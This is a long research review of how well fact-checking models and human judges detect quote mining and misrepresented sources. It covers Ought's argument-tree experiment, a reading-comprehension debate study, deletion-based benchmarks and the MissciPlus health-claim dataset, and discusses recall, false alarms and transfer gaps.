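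Even a careful count would partly measure which excerpts people like to copy. The Talk.Origins Archive points out that creationists pass these quotations around without checking the originals, so copying errors spread too. Several websites cite page 57 for the Eldredge and Tattersall excerpt, but neither half of it is on that page. If a hundred web pages carry the same excerpt with the same mistake, probably only one person chose where to cut it.

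Readers can dispute the labels too. In 2003 Dick Cheney said on television that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons", and critics of the war quoted him as claiming that Iraq already possessed them. The Fallacy Files calls this a contextomy, because he had referred earlier in the interview to Iraq's "pursuit" of such weapons and his office later issued a correction. One reader objected that Cheney might have been deliberately ambiguous. The site replied that the quotation misleads without its context, whatever Cheney intended.

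### Ought's experiment with partial evidence

The two collections contain only excerpts that someone has already exposed as misleading. Ought's 2020 experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews produced new excerpts and measured how people responded to them.

Ought's experts built 51 arguments, each about a different review, in the form of a tree. At the root is a claim that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Each tree has three versions:

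- At depth 0, judges see only the root claim.
- At depth 1, they also see quotes that support it and rebuttal quotes that a second expert chose.
- At depth 2, several subclaims support the root claim, and each subclaim has supporting quotes of its own. Rebuttal quotes accompany the steps.

The analysis covers only the 49 trees in which at least four people had judged every step. Participants made 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2, where a tree had about four steps on average. At depth 1, a judge saw 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal.

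For every step, each judge estimated the probability that the claim was true given the evidence shown. Ought then compared a chosen percentile of those estimates with a threshold. It accepted the root claim only if every step passed.

The table gives the results, with recall in Ought's sense, the share of *true claims* accepted. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true. (The first two rows cover all 51 trees.)

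| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The depth-2 precision of 0.91 depends on rejecting most of the true claims as well as most of the false ones. The judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims and 14 of the 24 true ones. If each rejection counted as a flag for a false claim, the procedure would have a recall of 96% and a false alarm rate of 58%.

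This is because, at depth 2, Ought used the 1st percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate anyone gave, so a single very sceptical judge at any step could usually get the claim rejected, and each tree had about 32 judgments where this could happen.

Ought also chose these settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.80. Other settings did much worse: with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and recall rose only to 0.50. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was also 0.60, and recall was 0.25. The results do not show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

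### What misled Ought's judges

Before the judges saw any evidence beyond the root claims, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right about 20 of the 51. After they saw the evidence, the average estimate for most steps was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. The experts, who had read the reviews, also considered their false claims more obviously false than the judges did.

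The false claim about high-school activists, described earlier, rested on two quotes: that "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats".

Ought described the typical pattern in such cases as support above 0.6 from the quote alone and below 0.1 with the full review, but did not measure these figures for each quote. If these figures are right, support falls by more than 0.5. The rule with a threshold of 0.30 would easily flag such an excerpt, provided the model had read enough of the review. But a small window around the quote could miss the scattered evidence about the activists' ages, just as a short rebuttal quote did.

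Judges also accepted bad arguments whose quotes were not the main problem. One false claim was that a reviewer was pleased that a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals could contain only quotes and no quote stated the flaw directly. Ought proposed allowing explanations in future rebuttals, but had not tested this.

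Context spread across a passage can support a claim as well as undermine one. One review has a long paragraph about the petty cruelties that the film's heroine, Ruth, endures before she snaps. The paragraph makes it fairly clear that the critic likes the film, although the critic never says so in any single sentence. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the judges rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed six of these rejections to evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. A detector will also face fair claims of this sort, and they may cause some of its false alarms.

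Ought reports several weaknesses in the experiment. Its own employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew the purpose of the study, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought excluded those who reported that this had influenced them. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment. Wei Dai, commenting on the announcement by Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether any more would follow.

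### Paying people to mislead

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a financial reason to choose misleading text. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had one right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers assigned the writer one of them to argue for. Each argument could be up to 500 characters and came with one to three snippets from the passage, each up to 250 characters.

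The writers did not learn which answers were right until after the judging, though they had read the stories and could often have worked it out. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one. Parrish and colleagues kept only wrong answers that had fooled at least three of five hurried readers, or that most people who had read the whole story picked as the best decoy.

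One question asks what shows the humility of a space pilot, Si Pond. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. To support it, the writer chose a snippet in which Pond wishes for "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward". The quote is genuine, but the writer's argument presented it as indifference to status symbols, when it could just as well mean that Pond wanted a better present.

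The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, with an average of 2.4 snippets each. Half of the arguments are for wrong answers. If the average is the same for both halves, people chose about 3,500 snippets to support wrong answers, far more than the two collections of mined quotes contain. But nobody has labelled the snippets. Some make a wrong answer look right, while others are probably just weak evidence for it.

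Parrish and colleagues then recruited 194 crowd workers as judges and gave them 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges who saw snippets could click on one to go to its place in the story and check the context, if they had time. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly, grouped by how the wrong answer had qualified.

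| How the wrong answer qualified | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Full readers picked it as the best decoy | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, even though half of the arguments behind them were for wrong answers. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in every group. In a survey of 91 of the judges, those who said they read the snippets had been more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

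Snippets helped these judges, but that does not mean people can resist mined quotes. The judges saw evidence for both answers, so a good snippet for one answer could offset a misleading one for the other, whereas the reader of a mined quote normally sees only one side. Even with this help, they got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, compared with half for guessing. Each extra snippet for an answer raised the share of judges choosing it by 2.8 percentage points, or by 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments.

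A closer test of quote mining would show judges only the snippets for the wrong answer, first without the story and then with it. Parrish and colleagues did not run this test, but they released the arguments and snippets, so another group could.

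## Why might a detector that catches deletions miss quote mining?

There are at least six reasons to expect a transfer gap. All six are hypotheses, and the evidence for them comes from related tasks such as fact-checking and question answering, so each needs a test that could show it is wrong.

### Deleted support and false support

In a typical fact-checking deletion, the program removes words that support the claim, so restoring them raises the entailment score. Restoring the context of a mined quote lowers it. The scores below are invented. The first row uses the film item from SufficientFacts, in which the program deleted "drama" from a sentence about *Vedam*.

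| Excerpt | Score alone | Score with context restored | Drop D(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vedam is a 2010 Indian film" | 0.35 | 0.98 | −0.63 |
| Darwin's "absurd" sentence | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

A detector that flags drops of more than 0.30 would flag the Darwin quote but miss *Vedam*. To do well on deletions like the one in *Vedam*, a developer would need another rule, such as flagging any excerpt that scores below 0.50 on its own. That rule would miss the Darwin quote and most other mined quotes, because people choose them for how well they seem to support the claim.

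This problem affects only some deletion tests. Atanasova and colleagues were studying missing evidence, so they avoided deletions that would reverse the evidence's stance. Another developer could have a program delete qualifications instead, such as the "if" clause that the creationist's list dropped from Joel Cracraft's sentence. The remaining text would give false support, as a mined quote does.

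A developer could test whether the difference matters by making both kinds of deletion in similar passages, with cuts of similar length, and running one detector on both. If recall is similar for both kinds at the same false alarm rate, the labels don't explain the gap.

### Context outside the window

When a program deletes words from a short passage, a small window of text is enough to restore them, but it would not cover the two pages between T. Neville George's remarks about the fossil record.

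Models can become much less accurate when even one necessary passage is missing. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested models on questions about documents with many pages. Accuracy was 39.2% with all the necessary pages, and fell to 18.5% or 15.9% with one removed, depending on which page it was. This is only an analogy for quote mining, because the removed pages supported an answer rather than undermining one. Omitting an undermining passage could be worse, because the remaining excerpt still looks like good evidence and gives little sign that anything is missing.

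Retrieving passages from the whole source helps only if the search finds the right ones. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. A model got credit only if it judged both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares GPT-4o's results when given the whole novel with its results when given excerpts of about 285 words each, chosen by BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

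| Text given to GPT-4o | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 51.0% |
| Whole novel | 58.2% |

GPT-4o is old, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores. With five excerpts, it did barely better than guessing. Searching by shared words is especially risky for detecting quote mining, because a passage that undermines a claim may share few words with it. In Ought's film example, a remark that someone is a college graduate undermines a claim about high-school activists without mentioning high school.

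Placing the undermining passage beside the excerpt by hand would test this explanation. If the detector still misses the excerpt, distance does not fully explain the failure.

### Context that the model fails to use

A model can be given the right text and still miss its significance. For instance, Mike Walter never says that his "cruise missile" was a metaphor, so the model has to infer this from his earlier mention of a jet.

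Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* that fact-checking benchmarks contain little of this kind of inference. They had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for examples from nine datasets, and most of that reasoning consisted of finding a passage that matched the claim. Combining several sentences was much rarer overall, although about half the examples in one dataset required it. The analysis may underestimate the amount of difficult reasoning in the datasets, because it leaves out the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official label.

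They also trained a small model to check claims. On the same nine datasets, its most common mistake, in 5.3% of examples, was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. In another 4.6%, it failed to combine information from several sentences. Both mistakes could make a detector miss quote mining, because a mined quote often shares words with the claim and the context that corrects it may be spread over several sentences. The model had only about a billion parameters, and a larger one might make different mistakes.

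The models of 2024 clearly did worse when the evidence was scattered. On the pairs of claims about novels, they averaged 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough to decide and 41.6% when deciding required reasoning over the whole book. Human readers found the task easy, and when a second reader checked 152 of the claims, the labels matched on 148.

For newer models the effect looks smaller. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models on 6,550 questions about long texts. They measured how far the necessary evidence was spread out:

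dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of a text's irrelevant words that lie between the first and last pieces of evidence. It equals (H − S) / (L − S), where L is the length of the text, S is the amount of evidence in it, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. If a text of 100,000 words contains 1,000 words of evidence spread over a stretch of 40,600, dispersion is 39,600 / 99,000, or 0.40.

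Qin and colleagues then estimated how the score changes when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile while the others stay the same.

| Property | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Share of the text that is evidence | −2.14 |
| Length of the text | −1.66 |
| Number of reasoning steps that depend on one another | −1.60 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 |

These effects are small, but they add up. Questions in the lowest third for both dispersion and share of evidence scored 6.5 points higher than questions in the highest third for both. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, accuracy falls substantially as the gaps between evidence pages grow. Neither result shows that dispersion itself causes the errors, because questions with scattered evidence may be harder in other ways.

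The position of the evidence can matter too. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the evidence for a claim at different points in filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the beginning or the end. On one dataset, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.82 with the evidence alone but only 0.52 with the evidence in the middle of the longest filler, below its 0.62 with no evidence. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B never fell below 0.75 with the evidence in the middle. The text around a real quotation is usually on the same subject, so it should be harder to ignore than an article about llamas.

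The excerpt may also sway how the model reads its context. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026), a model had to decide whether stated relations about the adoption of healthcare software were true. It accepted 162 of 176 true relations without seeing the supporting quote that another model had picked, but only 141 when it saw the quote. The paper attributes this drop to the model anchoring on weak quotes. A persuasive but misleading quote might instead push the model towards accepting a false claim, but the experiment did not test this.

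A developer could separate these problems by giving the model only the excerpt and the passages that undermine it. If the model now recognises the false support, it had trouble finding or combining the passages in the longer text. If it still fails to, it can't make the inference. If it already did well with the longer text, this explanation is wrong for that model.

### Traces of the program's edits

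A model can also pass a test by learning some accidental feature of how the items were made. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) named such features "annotation artifacts". It examined datasets of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences fell into habits, often adding "not" to create a contradiction or a purpose to create an open case. For example, given "A woman selling bamboo sticks", one worker wrote that she sells them to help provide for her family. A simple classifier that never saw the first sentence could predict many of the labels.

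Text from language models can have stronger artifacts than text written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that crowd workers had received for one of these datasets. They then trained classifiers on the second sentences alone. Accuracy was 72% on the human-written sentences and between 86% and 96% on those from the language models, where guessing would give about 33%. In the training set of 133,629 pairs made with GPT-4, "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times because the model so often used it to contradict a sentence. Deletion tests in which a language model rewrites the passage may have similar artifacts.

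Deleting text with a parser adds no telltale phrases, but it can leave a subtler trace, because a passage tends to share fewer words with a claim once the words that support the claim are gone. Overlap was already informative in FEVER, one of the sources of SufficientFacts, where it averages 69% for evidence that supports a claim and 54% for insufficient evidence. Atanasova and colleagues found signs that their models relied on it. On the HoVer items, the average overlap of passages that the models classified as insufficient was 61% after ordinary training and 68% after training on deletions and distractors, so the extra training seems to have reduced this reliance.

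A detector that treats little word overlap with the claim as a sign of missing evidence would tend to miss mined quotes, because a quote miner looks for words that match the claim. SufficientFacts partly guards against the cruder shortcut of flagging every deletion, since 775 of its items have harmless deletions. But a model that labelled every item insufficient would still be right 74% of the time.

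A developer can easily look for traces of deletion by hiding part of each item, training one classifier on the shortened passages alone and another on only the word overlap between passage and claim. If neither beats always guessing the most common label on new items, the detector probably didn't get its score from these shortcuts. This check matters most for detectors trained or tuned on deletions. A general model that was not trained on the test's training data is less likely to have learned its quirks.

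### Omissions that the test's filters exclude

The rules used to build the test exclude some kinds of text. Atanasova and colleagues kept an item only if all three of their models had judged the complete evidence correctly, which makes sense for studying the effect of a deletion. But this removes passages that at least one model misjudged even before the cut, and a real source may contain many of those. The program that made the deletions also cut only whole sentences or optional phrases from Wikipedia text, and it recognised only two common Wikipedia date formats.

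Such a program would not join text from pages far apart, as in the Eldredge and Tattersall excerpt. It also would not present a summary of George Gaylord Simpson's ideas as Eldredge's own. These misleading excerpts require a longer source and someone to choose the pieces, but no unusual grammar.

SufficientFacts also draws equally from the three groups of model votes, so its mix of easy and hard items doesn't match the mix among the program's own deletions, let alone among real omissions.

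Filtering may also have weakened some of the evidence that scattered context is a small problem. Where a source benchmark did not mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if a model answered it correctly three times out of three from the passages they had collected. This removed questions that were difficult even with all the evidence at hand. Scattering the evidence might have a larger effect on the discarded questions, but they would have to be tested to find out.

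Researchers could test the effect of the model votes directly by saving the discarded items, having people label a random sample and running the detector on it. If recall is the same as on the accepted items, the votes did not distort the measured recall. To test the parser's rules, people could make cuts by hand in the same passages, including cuts that the parser can't make.

### Facts that are not in the source

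Sometimes even the whole source isn't enough to refute a false claim. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Glockner, Hou and Gurevych studied how professionals refute such claims. They set aside 25 of 100 claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes because they depended on images, scam pages or similar material. The other 75 divide as follows.

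| Main way the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Examining the claimant's source or reasoning and showing that it did not justify the claim | 35 |
| Finding evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Reporting that no trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 |
| Relying on experts | 1 |

For 49 of the 75 claims (65%), the fact-checkers had to know what the claimant had relied on. One example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. No document was likely to state that vaccine production would spare the sharks, so fact-checkers refuted the claim's premise that the vaccines use squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. If someone supported this claim with an accurate quotation about squalene from an article on shark fishing, context expansion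 could restore the entire article without adding a sentence about what the vaccines contain.

A detector given only the text may also be unable to detect that a source is out of date or satirical. A claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women rested on a decade-old report, and a claim that a terrorist was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article.

Other cases in the study give grounds for optimism about quote mining. One claim, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts, was based on tax legislation. The legislation doesn't rule out spying, but a fact-checker who knows that the claimant relied on it can refute the claim by showing that the legislation doesn't support it. Finding the source is hard for an ordinary claim, but a quotation usually comes with one. The detector then has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient, which is the skill that a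 fact-checking deletion test measures.

Glockner and colleagues studied false claims in general, so their percentages don't measure how often readers need outside facts to recognise a mined quote. Researchers could measure this by giving readers only the excerpt, the claim and the full source. If the readers recognise nearly all the misleading excerpts, missing facts can't explain much of the gap. Any they miss are better counted separately, since no detector limited to the source could be expected to flag them.

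### How the mix of omissions changes recall

Even a detector that is equally good at each kind of omission on both tests can have a large transfer gap, because the kinds may be common in one test and rare in the other. Overall recall is a weighted sum:

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p is the share of misleading excerpts that have a given kind of omission, and r is the detector's recall on that kind. The shares add up to 1. The figures below are invented.

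| Where the missing context lies | Recall | Share of deletion test | Share of real mined quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause in the same sentence | 0.90 | 70% | 15% |
| An adjacent sentence | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |
| A distant passage | 0.30 | 5% | 60% |

The two sums are:

- Deletion test: (0.70 × 0.90) + (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.83
- Real mined quotes: (0.15 × 0.90) + (0.25 × 0.75) + (0.60 × 0.30) = 0.50

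The difference in the share of distant passages accounts for the entire gap of 33 percentage points. The deletion test has so few distant passages that the detector's weakness with them barely affects its score.

Recall on each kind of omission can differ between the tests as well. If part of the detector's 0.90 recall on clauses comes from picking up traces of the parser's edits, its recall might be only 0.70 on clauses that people leave out. Recall on real mined quotes would then fall to 0.47. With enough labelled excerpts, a developer can work out how much of a measured gap comes from the mix of omissions and how much from lower recall on the same kinds.

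The real shares are unknown. The claims about novels offer an indirect hint, since the people who wrote them had read the whole book and could write about any part of it. In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% could be settled with one or two sentences, 40% needed a longer continuous passage and 48% needed the whole book. But those readers were writing claims to test language models, and someone looking for a quote may well stop at the first convenient sentence.

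### Why the gap might be small

Much real quote mining omits nearby context. The words missing from George Kennan's remark about human rights were in the same sentence, and Condoleezza Rice's clarification was in the next one. If 40% of real omissions were clauses, 40% were adjacent sentences and 20% were distant passages, the hypothetical detector would have a recall of 0.72 on mined quotes, and the gap would shrink from 33 points to 11.

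A developer can also have the detector read the whole source instead of a small window. Qin and colleagues note that current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The novels in the 2024 study averaged about 127,000 tokens, so a whole book usually fits. Suppose reading the whole source raised recall on distant passages from 0.30 to 0.75 and changed nothing else. Recall would then be 0.86 on the deletion test and 0.77 on real mined quotes, a gap of about 8 points.

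Reading everything may not work that well. In *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems*, adding irrelevant pages to a complete set of necessary ones gradually lowered accuracy, from 54.4% to 43.2% for one small model and from 46.1% to 31.4% for another. But GPT-4o did better with whole novels than with excerpts. A checker can also combine the two methods. The one in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares a claim first with each chunk of text separately, then with all the chunks together, in case the evidence is spread across chunks or one part changes the meaning of another.

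The newest evidence supports reading the whole source. In tests by Qin and colleagues, moving from fairly short to fairly long texts lowered scores by only about 1 point when the evidence was concentrated and 2 points when it was dispersed. But those tests gave the model a specific question. A quote-mining detector has only the excerpt and the claim, and it must notice an undermining passage that neither mentions.

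A detector could even do better on real quote mining than on the deletion test. Some deletions are very subtle, such as the missing adverbs that Atanasova and colleagues' models detected only 21% of the time. Some mined quotes are cruder, with a flat denial in the next sentence of the source, and a detector given that sentence might catch them more easily.

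## Do fact-checking models notice misrepresented scientific papers?

Many false health claims cite a real study as proof. They are useful for testing a quote-mining detector because a person, not a program, chose what to take from the study and what to leave out. Professional fact-checkers have also explained what is wrong with many of them. The claims usually paraphrase the study instead of quoting it, so they are not strictly quote mining, but the fault is similar.

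### Tracing false claims to the studies they cite

For *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) started from 527 articles on HealthFeedback, a site where scientists review health claims. Annotators checked 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a misrepresented study. They could reconstruct the faulty argument in 184 of these cases, most of them about COVID-19.

Each argument has a false claim, one accurate statement from the study that makes the claim plausible, and one to five reasoning gaps, which are points where the claim goes beyond what the study showed. For each gap, the annotators wrote down the fact about the study that exposes it.

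They took these facts from the fact-checking articles, which explain the problem to lay readers, so the gaps are much easier to see than in the studies themselves. The follow-up dataset, MissciPlus, fixes this by linking the facts to passages in the original studies. For *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) could get the full study for 118 arguments and kept 114. Two biology students judged whether the passage conveys the fact in 2,257 passage-fact pairs. Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.602), and some of the disagreement came from pairs where the students were unsure.

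The students found a passage for 89% of the accurate statements but only 72% of the undermining facts. Nearly half of the undermining facts without a passage were about something missing from the study. For example, a study cited against masks had no comparison group without masks, and its authors had no reason to mention this because they were asking a different question. A detector that searches for an undermining passage will not find one in such a case, so it has to work out from the whole study that something is absent.

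### The chloroquine claim

One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. It cites a 2005 study that found a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection by a coronavirus. The claim differs from the study in three ways.

| What the claim is about | What the study tested |
|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Chloroquine |
| The virus that causes COVID-19 | The earlier SARS virus |
| Human patients | Cell cultures |

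The claim rests on results like those in one long passage, where low concentrations of chloroquine reduced infection by 50% and higher ones by up to 94%. The researchers start the passage by describing how they infected "Vero E6 cells" and then added the drug, which shows that they tested only cell cultures. They never mention in the passage that nobody had tried this on patients.

The sentence after the Darwin excerpt openly answers it. Here, the fact that undermines the claim is a routine detail of the method, in a paragraph that otherwise seems to support the claim strongly. Context expansion would easily include that detail, but the detector would still have to account for the fact that a result in cells may not hold in people.

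Some other cases are closer to Darwin's. In one, the claim is that the spike proteins produced after RNA vaccination can damage blood vessels, but the cited study concludes that vaccination could *protect* against such damage. The annotators classified this as a fallacy of exclusion, which means leaving out evidence against the claim. It was the most common of their nine fallacy types, although they also used it when nothing else fitted.

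### Searching a study for undermining passages

MissciPlus can test whether a program finds the passages in a full study that undermine a claim. The program gets the claim and a passage the claim rests on, then ranks every passage in the study. The table shows how often the top-ranked passage undermined the claim, and what share of the reasoning gaps the top ten covered.

| Ranking method | Top passage undermines the claim | Gaps covered by top ten |
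|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14% | 44% |
| Order in the study | 30% | 50% |
| Fact-checking model trained on three datasets | 34% | 55% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 62% | 60% |
| INSTRUCTOR (similar meaning) | 65% | 61% |

Even INSTRUCTOR, the best method overall, missed 39% of the gaps. The true figure may be a little lower, because the students labelled only some of the passages in each study and the rest don't count toward the score. Random order does well partly because several passages can reveal the same gap.

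BM25 did almost as well as INSTRUCTOR even though it only matches words, probably because the search query also included the passage the claim rests on. In trials on a separate part of the data, adding this passage raised mean average precision, which is higher when undermining passages are ranked nearer the top, from 0.283 to 0.554 for BM25 and from 0.388 to 0.582 for INSTRUCTOR.

A quote-mining detector always has the excerpt, so it can use the same method. Part of the gain is less impressive than it looks, though, because a passage tends to come first in its own search and often contains an undermining fact, as in the chloroquine study. When Glockner and colleagues removed such passages from the rankings, INSTRUCTOR lost much of its lead over the fact-checking model. They concluded that INSTRUCTOR doesn't really identify what is wrong with a claim. Still, the result suggests that a detector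 should closely examine the text around an excerpt before searching further away.

### Fact-checkers that read one passage at a time

Finding the right passages only helps if a model can interpret them. Glockner and colleagues trained four versions of a fact-checking model on existing datasets of scientific claims, then tested them on 84 false claims from MissciPlus. Each model judged 510 passages one at a time. A claim was rated "supported" if the model found at least one passage supporting it and none refuting it, and "mixed" if it found both kinds.

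| Training data | Accuracy on own test set | False claims judged supported | Refuted | Mixed | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 88.9% | 55.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| HealthVer | 82.1% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 13.8% |
| CovidFact | 90.7% | 36.9% | 12.1% | 51.0% | not an option |
| All three | 84.1% | 48.8% | 11.9% | 27.1% | 12.1% |

Glockner and colleagues counted any verdict except "supported" as a success. By that generous standard, recall was between about 45% and 63%. The CovidFact model scored highest, partly because it can't answer "insufficient evidence". It has to label every passage as supporting or refuting, which makes a mixed verdict much more likely.

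The models mostly classified passages that only undermine a claim as insufficient evidence or support, and rarely as refutation. The set-up partly explains this. "The experiments used cell cultures" shows only that one particular result is weak evidence that a drug cures COVID-19, not that the claim is false, and a model that reads each passage alone can't connect the passage to that result. But the models also missed the problem in passages that contain both the result and the undermining fact, which they classified much like passages that contain only the result.

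The 90.7% accuracy and 36.9% false acceptance figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not a transfer gap. In addition, none of these models learned from deletions, and there is no false alarm rate to hold fixed. CovidFact is a loose parallel, because a program made its false claims by altering true ones. The model trained on it detected these altered claims very well (its F1 for refuted claims was 93.1) but accepted more than a third of the false claims that people had made from real studies. The two sets of claims also differ in other ways, so training on the program's edits may not be the cause of these errors.

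### Language models with and without the study

Language models can read several passages together, which should give them an advantage. Glockner and colleagues asked four models whether the claims were true, first without the relevant passages and then with them. They also tested the models on 100 true claims from HealthVer and CovidFact.

| Model | False claims judged true, from memory | False claims judged true, with passages | True claims judged true, with passages |
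|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6% | 27.4% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 38.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.3% | 44.4% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 23.8% | 58.7% |

All four models accepted more false claims after reading the evidence. Their low acceptance rates when answering from memory aren't evidence of good judgement, because HealthFeedback's articles are public and the models may have learned the verdicts in training. Llama 2 also rejected most claims, including 69% of the true ones. The accurate findings in the passages seem to have influenced the models more than the facts that undermined the claims.

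GPT-4's recall and false alarm rate, calculated from these figures, depend on which answers count as flags. If every answer except "true" counts, recall is 73% but the false alarm rate is 45%. If only "false" counts, recall is 34% and the false alarm rate is 4%. Neither rule would make GPT-4 a good detector. The false alarm rates are rough because the true claims come from other datasets and have only one evidence passage each.

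The experiment compares giving a model no evidence with giving it a selection that contains both the supporting and the undermining passages, so it doesn't test the rule of scoring a claim twice. MissciPlus has the labels needed for that test. A developer could score each claim on the passage it rests on, then add the undermining passages and score it again to see whether the score falls.

### Finding fallacies everywhere

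A model might do better if prompted to look for faulty reasoning. Glockner and colleagues gave models the relevant passages, told them the argument was fallacious and asked them to state the false assumption behind it. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one known gap in 44% to 50% of the claims. With the simplified facts from the fact-checking articles, it did so in 58% to 62%. These figures are approximate because the answers were scored by a model that agreed with human judgements about 80% of the time. They suggest that even an old model could often explain a misrepresentation once told there was one.

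A detector isn't told in advance whether a claim relies on a fallacy. As a control, Glockner and colleagues changed the prompt to let a model answer that there was no fallacy, and ran it on true claims too.

| Model | Found a fallacy in false claims | Found a fallacy in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 92.3% |

Two of the three models found fallacies more often in the true claims. The models were close to useless as detectors, although their recall in the first column, from 85% to 99%, looks excellent on its own.

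Llama 3 was the only model to do better than chance. If it checked 1,000 citations and 100 of them misrepresented their source, at these rates it would flag 88 of the misleading citations and 705 of the 900 fair ones. Only 11% of the citations it flagged would be misleading, compared with 10% of citations picked at random.

GPT-4 was not part of this control, so it may have been better at separating good claims from bad. The prompt also came from an exercise in which every argument was fallacious, and Glockner and colleagues did not design it for that task. The result is still a good reason to distrust any detector whose developer reports recall but not false alarms.

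### Newer models on the same claims

These language models are old now, and a more recent experiment reran the 84 claims. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, tested GPT-5, two Claude models and the open model Qwen3-32B. The models answered from memory, with the selected passages, or with the full study. The table gives the results for a detailed prompt, which asked whether the claim faithfully represents the study and told the model to look for findings that the claim had distorted or exaggerated. (The figures from memory come from a separate prompt.)

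| Model | Accepted from memory | Accepted with passages | Accepted with full study | Rejected with full study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 19% | 16% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 18% | 15% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 20% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 27% | 39% | 45% |

The newer models did better than those of 2024, but they too accepted more false claims when they were given the study than when they answered from memory. Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 also gave the same verdict each time it saw the same claim and study, so running it again wouldn't have revealed its mistakes.

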